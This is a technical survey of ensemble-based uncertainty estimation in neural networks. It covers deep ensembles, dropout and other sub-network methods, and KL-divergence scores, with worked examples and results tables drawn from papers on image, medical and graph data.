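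A hairless cat with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 has z = w₂. A member that started with w₂ = 2.2 gives "cat" a probability of 0.9, and one that started with w₂ = −2.2 gives it 0.1. Their mutual information score is 0.531 bits, yet they agree on every furry animal if they learned the same w₁.

This depends on how the networks are trained. Many training procedures include weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. Weight decay would shrink w₂ in both members until both returned 50/50, and the score would fall to zero even though neither had learned anything about hairless cats. Real networks also reuse the same weights for many features, so their behaviour on new inputs is partly learned and partly left over from the random start.

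### Two readings of the spread

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the network's weights and gives more probability to settings that explain the training labels well. The Bayesian prediction averages over the resulting distribution, called the posterior, but computing this average exactly is impractical for a large network. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented deep ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, but *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) interprets them as an approximation that replaces the posterior with a few equally weighted points, each at one of its local peaks.

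Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, also favour the Bayesian reading. They argue that many settings of a modern network's weights fit the training data well but behave differently on new inputs, so averaging over them matters a great deal. They report that deep ensembles can come closer to the Bayesian average prediction than standard Bayesian approximations do. In their view, an accurate average does not require samples from the posterior, or even a faithful approximation to it.

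An ensemble of separately trained networks may estimate the average prediction well and still give a badly wrong estimate of model uncertainty, because the same average can come with very different mutual information scores. Nothing in the training procedure makes the chance that a network ends in a given valley of the loss match that valley's posterior probability.

Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, offer a frequentist account, which asks how much the prediction would change if someone collected the data and trained the network again. They first show that with n training examples, the Bayesian mutual information is approximately

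(1/2n) Σₖ σₖ²/pₖ

Here pₖ is the true probability of label k, and σₖ²/n is the variance in its predicted probability due to the finite training set. Doubling the data should therefore halve the score. The expression has the same form as the Cₖ of Toure and Stephens, a variance divided by twice a probability.

They then show how to estimate this quantity without a posterior. Give every training example a random weight, train a network on the reweighted data, repeat this many times, and compute the mutual information score of the resulting networks. As n grows, the ratio between this score and the Bayesian one approaches 1. The proof assumes that

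- some setting of the weights gives the true label probabilities for every input;
- the data can single out that setting;
- predictions change smoothly with the weights;
- the prior does not rule out the correct setting;
- training finds the best-fitting weights.

If several networks with different random seeds are trained on each reweighted dataset, the score is exactly the sum of two terms. The first is the average mutual information among networks that share a dataset, which comes from randomness in training. The second is the mutual information among the datasets' average predictions, which comes from data sampling.

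For example, suppose two networks trained on dataset A give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, and two trained on dataset B give 0.3 and 0.1. The score for all four is 0.325 bits, of which 0.047 bits come from training randomness and 0.278 from data sampling. Someone who had only dataset A would measure 0.047 bits. Disagreement within a deep ensemble likewise reflects only training randomness, because all its members share one dataset.

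Whether this matters depends on the size of the missing part, which Jain and Bates measured on small photographs, reduced ImageNet images, skin lesions and news articles. They trained ten networks on each of ten reweighted datasets, or four networks on each of four for ImageNet, and trained a deep ensemble on the original data for comparison. The first two columns of numbers are slopes of lines fitted across the test inputs.

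| Task | Data-sampling part ÷ training-randomness part | Deep ensemble score ÷ training-randomness part | Rank correlation of the latter two |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News topics | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

By these ratios, training randomness makes up roughly 65% to 83% of the total, and deep ensembles capture most of it. The data-sampling part may be even smaller, because averaging ten networks per dataset, or four for ImageNet, leaves some training randomness that gets counted as a difference between datasets. If every network had an independent seed, this would add roughly 0.1 to the ratio, or 0.25 for ImageNet.

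Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work because they capture the larger part of an estimate that is correct for large samples. Their experiments support the claim that this part is larger, but the link to their theorem is weak. If only one setting of the weights is best and training always finds it, the random seed should make almost no difference. The theorem therefore applies when training randomness is negligible, but that randomness dominates in the experiments. Jain and Bates themselves doubt that neural networks satisfy the assumption of a correctly specified model with identifiable weights.

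They also suggest that training a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. This makes sense for the average prediction, which depends less on any one random initialization as members are added. But the mutual information score tends to rise slightly, because a larger ensemble samples the spread of possible predictions more fully.

### When the members see different data

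In medical imaging, many ensembles vary the data as well as the seed. nnU-Net, a common program for outlining organs and tumours, uses five-fold cross-validation by default. It divides the training cases into five groups and trains five networks, each with a different group left out. Because training already produces these networks, researchers often use their disagreement to estimate model uncertainty.

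*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) checked 14 papers on uncertainty in medical image segmentation, the task of labelling every point of an image. Ten said they used deep ensembles, but seven of those had used cross-validation.

To see whether the difference matters, Kirscher and colleagues trained both kinds of ensemble with the same architecture and settings. They used 80% of the training cases for each of the five cross-validation networks and all of the cases for each of the five deep ensemble networks. The data were 19 MRI scans of the pelvis, 89 abdominal CT scans and 749 photographs of the retina, with outlines drawn by three to six experts per image. They trained the networks for a fixed time and did not use the held-out cases to choose the final weights.

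In the table, each cell gives the cross-validation result followed by the deep ensemble result, multiplied by 100.

| Measure | MRI | CT | Retina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the experts' consensus (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Average calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Correlation of total uncertainty with expert disagreement (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |
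| Average error when the system refers uncertain cases (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |

Deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, and each difference was statistically significant. Cross-validation matched the experts' disagreement slightly but significantly better on the CT scans and retinal photographs. Kirscher and colleagues recommend deep ensembles for deciding which cases to refer to a doctor, and cross-validation for finding ambiguous regions. Using deep ensembles for referral has less support than the calibration results suggest, because none of the three differences in the last row is significant. On scans from other sites or with unusual anatomy, neither kind of ensemble was consistently better, and one of these tests had only four patients.

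Unlike cross-validation members, deep ensemble members all train on the same data, and each has 25% more data than a cross-validation member. Either difference could account for better calibration. Training five networks on the same 80% of cases would separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include this.

Kirscher and colleagues describe the variation caused by different training subsets as a separate effect mixed in with model uncertainty, while Jain and Bates count variation from data sampling as part of model uncertainty. Jain and Bates's view fits the definition better, because someone who would have learned different probabilities from another sample is unsure what the true probabilities are.

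Five-fold cross-validation is a poor way to measure how much networks vary from one training sample to another. Any two of the five networks share three quarters of their training cases, so they resemble each other more than networks trained on fresh samples would. For a simple average, the variance among the five estimates is only a quarter of the true sampling variance. For a neural network, random seeds add further variation, and there is no simple correction.

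### Networks that agree despite separate training

Deep ensembles can also fail because separate training produces too little disagreement. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) studied networks that work on graphs, such as molecules or road maps, in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* Each layer of these networks combines the features of a node, such as an atom or a road junction, with those of its neighbours. Vieira and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on eight datasets and repeated each experiment ten times.

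In classification, the mutual information score rarely exceeded 10% of the maximum possible entropy, and most of the total uncertainty came from the data. Averaging the five networks raised the likelihood of the correct labels by less than 1% over a single network. When the networks predicted numbers instead of labels, the typical gain was about 5% and the best was about 14%. Vieira and colleagues give roughly 20% as typical in computer vision. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues report a drop in log loss from 0.959 to 0.809 on ImageNet, which is a similar gain of exp(0.150) − 1, or 16%.

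The small gains are themselves evidence of agreement. For a correct label y, the members' average log loss exceeds the ensemble's by

(1/M) Σₘ log(p̄(y)/pₘ(y))

which is never negative and is zero only if all members give y the same probability. For predicted numbers, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's average prediction but removed the members' disagreement from its stated uncertainty. On two of three datasets the log loss hardly changed, so nearly all the benefit had come from slightly better predictions.

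They also tested two datasets under distribution shift by training on nodes whose neighbours have few links to each other and testing on nodes in tightly connected neighbourhoods. Average precision in the classification task fell from 0.617 to 0.474, and the share of variance explained in the regression task fell from 0.599 to 0.360. The ensemble still did little to correct its members' predictions, improving likelihood by less than 1% on the first task and less than 3% on the second. The larger errors do not prove that the members should have disagreed, because the labels in the new neighbourhoods may be harder to predict.

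The members ended up with different weights. Averaging their weights into one network generally gave worse results than using a single member, as one would expect if they were in different valleys of the loss. Fort and colleagues found that networks in separate valleys computed different functions on photographs, but here the members computed nearly the same function.

Vieira and colleagues trace this to the way the networks mix information between neighbours, which makes neighbouring predictions similar. They measure the roughness of a set of predictions by adding up the squared differences across all edges. If every member fits the training nodes exactly, the total variance among members satisfies

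total variance ≤ (ρ − E)/λ

Here ρ is an upper limit on the members' average roughness, E is the least roughness that any predictions fitting the training labels can have, and λ is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Suppose a chain has three nodes, and each member predicts 0 at both ends, as the labels require, and its own value f in the middle. A member's roughness is then f² + f² = 2f², E is 0 and λ is 2. If the average roughness is at most 0.02, the variance of f cannot exceed 0.01, regardless of how the members were randomly initialized.

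The bound shows how a shared architecture can force the members to agree, but not that their agreement is wrong. If neighbouring nodes do have similar labels, the agreement is justified. Vieira and colleagues also mention reports that disagreement vanishes in very large networks of other kinds, so smoothing between neighbours is not the only possible cause.

An experiment on predicting traffic speeds at unmeasured places in a road network provides better evidence that separately trained networks can agree without justification. A single graph network had a log loss of 2.51 and an ensemble of five had 2.39, while a baseline that predicted the same average and spread everywhere had 1.37. The ensemble predicted speeds more accurately than the baseline, so its higher loss must have come from overconfidence. A Bayesian version of the network, which learned a distribution over its weights, had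 a loss of 1.32 with almost the same accuracy as the ensemble. The Bayesian version had half as many units per layer, so the comparison is not exact, but the result suggests that this kind of network can represent uncertainty that repeated training misses.

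## Sub-networks drawn from one model

Few people can afford to train a very large model several times. A cheaper option is to train one network and use its sub-networks as the ensemble members. A sub-network is a part or variant of the full network that can make predictions by itself. The formulas for total uncertainty, average entropy and mutual information stay the same. The members share most of their weights, so something other than separate training has to make them differ.

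### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At every training step it sets each unit's output to zero with probability p, the dropout rate, and multiplies the surviving outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep their average level the same. Most people switch it off after training. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on:

1. Train one network with dropout.
2. For a new input, draw a random mask, which determines the units to drop, and run the network.
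3. Repeat this T times with a fresh mask each time.
4. Treat the T predictions as members, average their probabilities and compute the mutual information score.

A layer of 1,000 units has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible dropout masks. Each mask gives a different ensemble member, and together the members take up no more memory than one network. Prediction takes more computation, however, because each member needs its own forward pass. Gal and Ghahramani interpreted the procedure as approximate Bayesian inference, with random masks standing in for draws from the posterior.

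*Masksembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Durasov, Bagautdinov and colleagues) gives two reasons why the sub-networks sampled by dropout tend to resemble one another. First, any two random masks keep many of the same units. Second, the masks change at every training step, so each unit has to work with any combination of other units, which pushes all the sub-networks towards the same predictions.

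### How the dropout rate sets the spread

Suppose a classifier computes a score z for "cat" by adding up contributions c₁, c₂, … from the units in its last hidden layer, and gives "cat" the probability 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Dropout turns each contribution into 0 with probability p and into cᵢ/(1 − p) otherwise. The mean of z is still Σᵢ cᵢ, and its variance is

p/(1 − p) × Σᵢ cᵢ²

With four units contributing 0.55 each, z is 2.2 without dropout, and "cat" gets a probability of 0.9. Averaging over all possible masks gives these results:

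| Dropout rate | Standard deviation of z | Average probability of "cat" | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.895 | 0.011 |
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 0.859 | 0.084 |

Both rows use the same image and trained weights, but the score is more than seven times as large in the second. The layer's width also matters. If 400 units contribute 0.0055 each, z is still 2.2, but its variance is a hundred times smaller.

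In practice, people retrain the network when they change the dropout rate, and the new weights may partly compensate. But the basic method does not ensure that the spread matches the uncertainty left by the training data. A raw score of 0.08 bits therefore means little by itself, and scores from different dropout rates, different layers or differently built masks are not comparable. Scores from one network at one rate can still rank inputs, because Σᵢ cᵢ² varies from input to input, and the AUROC depends only on the ranking.

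The ranking can also miss unfamiliar images. Contributions of 2 and −2 cancel to give z = 0, and dropping either one changes the prediction a lot. An image that activates none of the units also gives z = 0, but it does so under every mask, so the sub-networks all agree. This could happen with the hairless cat if it triggers few of the features that the network learned from furry cats.

The spread does respond to training data, though weakly. In Kendall and Gal's experiment on road scenes, four times as many training images lowered the dropout variance by only 31%, while the large-sample rule of Jain and Bates predicts a 75% drop. That rule may not apply to a network of that size, but the gap matters to anyone who reads the variance as a measure of how much uncertainty the data have removed.

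### Masks with a chosen overlap

Masksembles, the method of Durasov and colleagues, uses a small fixed set of masks instead of continually drawing new random ones. The user chooses the number of masks, the number of units u that each mask keeps, and a scale S of at least 1. The method draws each mask's units at random from a pool of about u × S, then removes any unit that no mask keeps. During training, each example goes through one randomly chosen mask. Prediction takes one forward pass per mask.

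The scale controls the overlap, defined as the number of units that two masks share divided by the number that at least one of them keeps. Two random masks share u/S units on average and together cover 2u − u/S, so the overlap is about

1/(2S − 1)

All the masks are identical at S = 1, but as S grows very large they share almost no units and the members become separate small networks. With infinitely many masks, the method becomes Monte Carlo dropout with a rate of 1 − 1/S. Dropout masks at rate p therefore have an overlap of (1 − p)/(1 + p), which is 33% at a rate of 0.5 and 82% at a rate of 0.1. Durasov and colleagues found that dropout worked best on CIFAR-10 at a rate of about 0.1, where the members share most of their units.

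They compared the methods using four members each. The AUROC is for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 training time | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.89 | 0.91 | 10 min | 0.71 | 50 h |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.90 | 0.92 | 12 min | 0.69 | 80 h |
| Masksembles | 0.92 | 0.94 | 16 min | 0.70–0.72 | 55–70 h |
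| Four separate networks | 0.92 | 0.94 | 40 min | 0.74 | 200 h |

On CIFAR-10, Masksembles matched the ensemble of separate networks with 2.3 times the weights of one network instead of four times. On ImageNet, the masked network was the same size as a single network. Durasov and colleagues describe its results there as very close to the ensemble's, which is fair for calibration, but its accuracy was two to four percentage points lower. Accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.70 as they reduced the overlap between masks from 0.7 to 0.2. In a network of fixed size, masks that overlap less keep fewer units, so each member is weaker.

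### Other ways to share one network

Havasi and colleagues introduced the multi-input multi-output network (MIMO), which takes M images at once and has M outputs, without using masks. During training the images are unrelated, and output m has to predict the label of image m. The other images don't help with this, so training tends to divide the network into M sub-networks that barely interact. At test time the user supplies the same image M times and gets M predictions from a single forward pass. Only the first and last layers have to grow. Capacity limits the method, because all the sub-networks have to fit into the weights of one network. Showing the same image at several inputs during part of the training lets the sub-networks share features but also makes them less independent.

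BatchEnsemble keeps one shared weight matrix W per layer and gives each member m two short vectors, rₘ and sₘ. The member's weight from input j to output i is

Wᵢⱼ × rₘ(i) × sₘ(j)

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each extra member adds only 2,000 numbers. Training adjusts the shared weights and the members' vectors together. To predict with M members, the user copies the input M times and processes the copies as one batch. This method saves memory but takes about M times the arithmetic of one network.

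Multiplying by two vectors limits how a member can change the matrix. A member can double the effect of input 1 relative to input 2, but only for all outputs at once, whereas a separately trained network could do it for just one output. As with dropout, the user also sets the starting spread. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) draw the vectors' initial entries from a normal distribution with mean 1 in *probly*, a software package and benchmark for uncertainty methods, using a standard deviation of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 for ImageNet.

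A shared trunk with several heads is simpler still. The trunk is all of the network except the last layer or last few layers, and each head is a separate copy of those final layers. Prediction takes one pass through the trunk and one short computation per head. No head can recover information the trunk has discarded, so if two images have the same trunk features, each head makes the same prediction for both.

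Single-layer heads on a fixed trunk have a further problem, because their log loss has no separate local minima. Any two heads trained on the same examples for long enough will approach the same lowest loss, and with weight decay only one setting of the weights achieves it. Any remaining disagreement comes from stopping early or from randomness in the last training steps.

Antorán and colleagues used the same network cut off at different depths as the members. A shared output layer makes a prediction after each block, so one forward pass produces a prediction for every depth. Training fits the network's weights and a probability q(d) for each depth d. These probabilities replace the equal weight 1/M in the average and in the mutual information formula. The members are far from independent, because deeper ones build on the features of shallower ones.

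The learned probabilities can also suppress disagreement. If two depths give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, equal weights yield a score of 0.531 bits, but weights of 0.99 and 0.01 yield only 0.025. Bayesian updating quickly moves the weights towards such an imbalance. If one depth's average log loss over 50,000 training examples is just 0.001 bits lower than another's, the total difference is 50 bits. If the two depths began with equal probability, the better one ends up favoured by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, to 1. Disagreement between depths can therefore add much to the score only if they fit the training data almost equally well.

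### A distribution over part of one network's weights

Subnetwork inference sounds like another method of this kind, but its "subnetwork" cannot make predictions by itself. Daxberger and Nalisnick, in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*, describe four steps:

1. Train one network in the usual way.
2. Estimate from the curvature of the loss how much each weight could vary, ignoring correlations between weights, and select the weights with the largest variances.
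3. Fit a multivariate bell curve to the selected weights, this time with all their correlations, and leave every other weight at its trained value.
4. Predict with the whole network, averaging over the possible values of the selected weights.

Daxberger and Nalisnick use a subset of the weights to keep the correlation matrix small. A ResNet-18, a common image classifier, has about 11 million weights, so the full matrix would have about 10¹⁴ entries. They select 42,000 weights, or 0.38%, which reduces the matrix to under two billion entries.

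The first test of subnetwork inference used a small network with 2,600 weights to fit a curve to two separate clusters of points. A Gaussian over just 26 weights that included their correlations gave more uncertainty in the gap between the clusters than a Gaussian over all 2,600 that ignored correlations. Later tests used image classifiers on rotated digits and corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. On both, subnetwork inference gave the correct labels a higher likelihood than a deep ensemble of five networks did. The choice of weights was essential, since subnetworks of randomly selected weights gave poorly calibrated predictions on both tests.

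Every draw stays close to one trained network, so the method cannot represent the different low-loss regions that separate training runs reach. The spread of the draws does have a better basis than a dropout rate, because in the standard version of this approximation the curvature adds up over the training examples, so more data make the bell curve narrower. The user still has to choose the width of the prior, which matters most for weights that the data barely constrain.

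### Ensembles of pruned attention heads

Sub-networks can also be made by removing attention heads from a transformer, the architecture behind most language models and many image classifiers. Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel and pass information between parts of the input, and a small feed-forward network, which then processes each part separately. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (Gabetni, Curci and colleagues, 2025) copies one pretrained transformer three times, removes different heads from each copy and fine-tunes the copies separately. It then merges the copies by averaging the weights of their feed-forward networks while keeping the remaining heads separate. One forward pass through the merged network, called Hydra Ensembles, produces three predictions.

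Their image classifier has 12 heads per layer, and each copy keeps about 8 for ImageNet and 10 for CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. One version removes the heads that seem to matter least for the training loss. A second chooses heads by their effect on accuracy and on out-of-distribution detection, which requires a validation set of out-of-distribution images. The table gives results for the second version, using ensembles of three members and averaging AUROC over several out-of-distribution collections.

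| Method | ImageNet accuracy (%) | ImageNet log loss | ImageNet AUROC | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intact network | 80.7 | 0.71 | 0.844 | 0.855 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 80.3 | 0.73 | 0.837 | 0.847 |
| BatchEnsemble | 80.5 | 0.72 | 0.843 | 0.863 |
| MIMO | 80.6 | 0.72 | 0.836 | 0.881 |
| Deep ensemble | 82.2 | 0.65 | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| One pruned network | 80.2 | 0.77 | 0.857 | 0.898 |
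| Three pruned networks, merged | 80.9 | 0.74 | 0.863 | 0.894 |

The merged network is better than the deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar images, but its accuracy is lower, and its log loss is worse than that of the single intact network. Most of its advantage in detection seems to come from the choice of heads rather than from having three members. One pruned network achieves about two thirds of the improvement on ImageNet and does slightly better than all three together on CIFAR-100. Similarly, when Gabetni and colleagues pruned an image-and-text model without fine-tuning, the AUROC was 0.708 for the intact model, 0.769 for one pruned copy and 0.768 for three.

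The comparison also favours the pruned networks, because Gabetni and colleagues used out-of-distribution images to help choose those networks' heads but not to build the deep ensemble. They did keep those image collections out of the test. The version that needs no out-of-distribution images scored 0.854 on ImageNet, level with the deep ensemble, and 0.889 on CIFAR-100.

On out-of-distribution images, disagreement measured by mutual information was 0.12 for copies with different heads removed and 0.23 for a deep ensemble whose members were pretrained separately. On ordinary images, the scores were 0.05 and 0.06. When all three copies had lost the same heads and differed only in the randomness of fine-tuning, the score rounded to 0.00 on both kinds of image. Members fine-tuned separately from one pretrained network can therefore agree almost completely.

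The savings depend on the hardware. With 16-bit arithmetic, the ImageNet test took 23.1 seconds for the intact network, 24.6 for the merged one and 69.1 for the deep ensemble. With 32-bit arithmetic, the times were 31.3, 82.4 and 94.4 seconds. The merged network performs 88% as many operations as the deep ensemble, so it is faster mainly because it does them in parallel. Even the 16-bit result may overstate its speed advantage, because a single pruned network took 13.2 seconds while performing only 12% fewer operations than the intact one, which suggests that the pruned networks ran on faster code. The memory saving is more certain, since the merged network has 116 million weights and the deep ensemble has 260 million.

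### The probly benchmark

Hofman and colleagues tested 23 methods on two image collections, with three runs of each. On CIFAR-10 they trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch, and on ImageNet they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, a larger network of the same type. They used 100 forward passes for dropout and ten members for each of the other ensembles.

The benchmark includes two tasks that need no further training. In selective prediction, the system rejects the inputs with the highest total uncertainty, and the score is its accuracy on the rest, averaged over all rejection rates. In out-of-distribution detection, the ensembles rank images by mutual information. Out-of-distribution images are called "near" or "far" depending on how closely they resemble the training classes.

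| Method | CIFAR-10: selective, near, far | ImageNet: selective, near, far |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.993, 0.872, 0.912 | 0.927, 0.777, 0.779 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.990, 0.838, 0.894 | 0.921, 0.773, 0.780 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.993, 0.875, 0.905 | 0.912, 0.751, 0.761 |
| Shared trunk, ten heads | 0.994, 0.502, 0.498 | 0.902, 0.681, 0.733 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.997, 0.901, 0.928 | 0.935, 0.783, 0.820 |

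On CIFAR-10, heads on a shared trunk do slightly better than one network at selective prediction, but their disagreement is no better than guessing at identifying unfamiliar images. Good predictions can therefore be a misleading sign that disagreement is useful. This result would be expected of single-layer heads that have all learned nearly the same function.

Dropout and BatchEnsemble do no better than a single network on most of these measures, even though a single network has no members to compare. Gabetni and colleagues found much the same for transformers on ImageNet. Hofman and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5, which may partly explain the dropout result. With a rate of about 0.1, the dropout network of Durasov and colleagues did slightly better than a single network at detection on CIFAR-10.

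Deep ensembles lead this group on every measure, but they take much longer to train. Hofman and colleagues report about 5 hours of training for ensembles on CIFAR-10 and 25 hours on ImageNet, compared with half an hour and 3 hours for one network. On near images, the ImageNet ensemble improves on a single network by only 0.006, perhaps because its members all started from the same pretrained weights.

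The choice of disagreement measure can affect results as much as the choice of ensemble members. Hofman and colleagues also scored the same deep ensembles by the difference between the highest and lowest entropy among all distributions that keep each label's probability within the range its members predict. On CIFAR-10, this raised the near AUROC from 0.901 to 0.918 and the far AUROC from 0.928 to 0.952. A measure based on the error rate, which is zero whenever all members choose the same label, lowered the near AUROC from 0.901 to 0.799 for the deep ensemble and from 0.838 to 0.608 for dropout.

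Mutual information gave its least encouraging results on a third task, active learning. Hofman and colleagues averaged test accuracy over successive rounds of labelling on a large synthetic dataset with five classes. One ordinary network with randomly chosen examples averaged 0.875.

| Members | Examples chosen by mutual information | Examples chosen by total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.655 | 0.822 |
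| BatchEnsemble | 0.690 | 0.844 |
| Shared trunk, ten heads | 0.847 | 0.864 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.783 | 0.857 |

Every combination did worse than the ordinary network with random choices. Hofman and colleagues suggest that total uncertainty has an advantage because data uncertainty is high near the boundaries between classes, where labels are informative. Another possible reason is that each round adds many labels at once, and the inputs with the highest mutual information may be nearly identical. On CIFAR-10 the choice between the two scores made almost no difference. Dropout reached 0.817 with either, and one network with random choices reached 0.794.

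## Divergence between a full network and its sub-networks

When someone makes sub-networks by dropping units or stopping at an earlier layer, the full network is still there and can make its own prediction. The mutual information score ignores that prediction, because it compares the sub-networks only with their own average. Another option is to compare each sub-network with the full network. If f(k) is the probability that the full network gives to label k, the score is the average KL divergence

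D = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖f)

This score contains the mutual information score. The identity behind the case for mutual information holds for any single prediction, so it also holds for f. It comes from splitting log₂(pₘ(k)/f(k)) into log₂(pₘ(k)/p̄(k)) + log₂(p̄(k)/f(k)), where p̄(k) is the sub-networks' average probability. After weighting by pₘ(k), adding over the labels and averaging over the sub-networks, the first part is the mutual information and the second is the divergence of the mean from the full network:

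D = (1/M) Σₘ KL(pₘ‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖f)

Suppose the full network outputs (0.8, 0.2) and two sub-networks output (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5). Their KL divergences from the full network are 0.053 and 0.322 bits, which average 0.187. The sub-networks' mean is (0.7, 0.3), their mutual information is 0.147 bits, and the divergence of the mean from the full network is 0.041 bits. The mutual information and the divergence of the mean add up to the average divergence, apart from rounding. The table compares this pair with two other pairs for the same full network.

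| Sub-networks | Score D (bits) | Mutual information | Divergence of the mean from the full network |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.187 | 0.147 | 0.041 |
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.322 | 0 | 0.322 |

The last pair has the highest score even though its two sub-networks agree perfectly.

*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* includes the general form of this score. With the full network as the predicting model, D is the expected extra log loss when a randomly chosen sub-network has the right probabilities. This is a strange assumption if the sub-networks are worse than the full network. The reverse divergence, KL(f‖pₘ), is the expected extra log loss from predicting with a sub-network when the full network has the right probabilities. It averages 0.171 bits for the first pair, but it does not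 split into mutual information plus a remainder.

### What the second term picks up

Even harmless removals can make the second term positive. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), Gal and Ghahramani's preprint on Monte Carlo dropout, mentions earlier work that used the full network with scaled weights as a quick approximation to the average over dropout masks. If dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, the full network's score for "cat" equals the average of the sub-networks' scores, but its probability differs from the average of their probabilities because softmax is nonlinear. In the earlier example with four units and a dropout rate of 0.5, the full network gives "cat" a probability of 0.900, while the average over the masks is 0.859. The mutual information is 0.084 bits, and the second term adds 0.012 bits.

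Removing a third of a network's units may also make its predictions vaguer on every image, including images much like those it was trained on. If all the sub-networks become vaguer in the same way, their mutual information stays low while the second term grows. That growth reflects how much the network depended on the missing units and has little to do with whether the training data were enough to determine the right answer.

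Familiar inputs provide a control. If the second term is 0.041 bits for the hairless cat and the same sub-networks average 0.040 bits on held-out photographs of furry cats, the hairless cat is not unusual by this measure, and the score mostly reflects damage. If they average 0.002 bits on furry cats, the removed parts mattered more for the unfamiliar animal. The comparison is fairer between images to which the full network gives similar probabilities, because KL divergence is very sensitive to changes in probabilities near 0 and 1. Comparing the two terms separately also helps, because a large constant amount of damage might otherwise obscure a rise in mutual information.

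The control can show that a high score reflects ordinary pruning damage, but it cannot rule out such damage. Many pruning methods remove the parts of the network that matter least for the training loss. Those parts may be needed only for unusual images, so pruning could do more damage on the inputs that the score is supposed to flag.

### Comparing early layers with the last one

Daneshvar and Samavi (2025), in *GNN's Uncertainty Quantification using Self-Distillation*, start from almost exactly this score. They put a small classifier after each layer of a graph neural network and treat the deepest classifier as the full network. During training, the shallower classifiers learn both to predict the correct labels and to imitate the deepest one, which is called self-distillation. Their score sums the shallower classifiers' KL divergences from the deepest one, so it equals D multiplied by the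 number of shallower classifiers.

Training the shallow classifiers to imitate the full network directly lowers the divergence on the training data, so it should make the control on familiar inputs easier to pass. Any divergence that remains on a new input then means either that the imitation did not generalize to that input or that the shallow classifiers lack the features they need.

One of their datasets, MIMIC-IV, contains hospital records, and the network predicts whether a patient will return within 30 days. Two patients had the same score, 0.1082 nats, but very different predictions:

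| Probability of no readmission | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 0.879 | 0.579 |
| Second classifier | 0.991 | 0.682 |
| Deepest classifier | 0.975 | 0.475 |

For the first patient, all three classifiers predict the same label. For the second, both shallow classifiers disagree with the deepest one. Daneshvar and Samavi conclude that the score misses an important difference. The score per shallow classifier is 0.054 nats for both patients, but the identity splits it differently. For the first patient, 0.031 is mutual information and 0.023 is the divergence of the mean from the deepest classifier. For the second, the parts are 0.006 and 0.048. The second patient's shallow classifiers largely agree with each other and differ together from the full network, so reporting the two terms separately would have distinguished the patients.

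Daneshvar and Samavi replace the KL divergence with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their midpoint and is always finite. They also give a classifier more weight if its top label differs from the deepest classifier's, with the largest weights for the deeper layers. The new score is 0.0207 for the first patient and 0.0438 for the second. Without the extra weights, the second patient's score would be about 0.027, so most of the difference between the two scores comes from weights designed to raise the score when top labels differ. The deepest classifier was right about both patients, and the paper does not test whether the new score finds errors better than the old one.

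The test on unfamiliar data used a second dataset of enzyme structures, with one of the six classes left out of training. The method's predictions had higher entropy on the missing class, as did those of dropout and an ensemble of separate networks. This supports using output entropy but does not test the divergence score. The reduction in computation is clearer. On the hospital records, training took 320 seconds, compared with 881 for the ensemble and 293 for one network, and predictive performance was similar.

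*Shallow-Deep Networks* (2018) applies the same idea to photographs. It adds six internal classifiers to an image network, after roughly 15%, 30%, 45%, 60%, 75% and 90% of the computation. The new classifiers can be trained alone, with the original network frozen, or together with the whole network from scratch. The accuracies below are percentages on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

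| Network | Original network | Best internal classifier, original frozen | Best internal classifier, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 58.6 | 59.3 | 63.1 |
| ResNet-56 | 53.9 | 50.1 | 54.1 |
| Wide ResNet | 60.3 | 54.6 | 62.2 |
| MobileNet | 59.3 | 58.3 | 59.6 |

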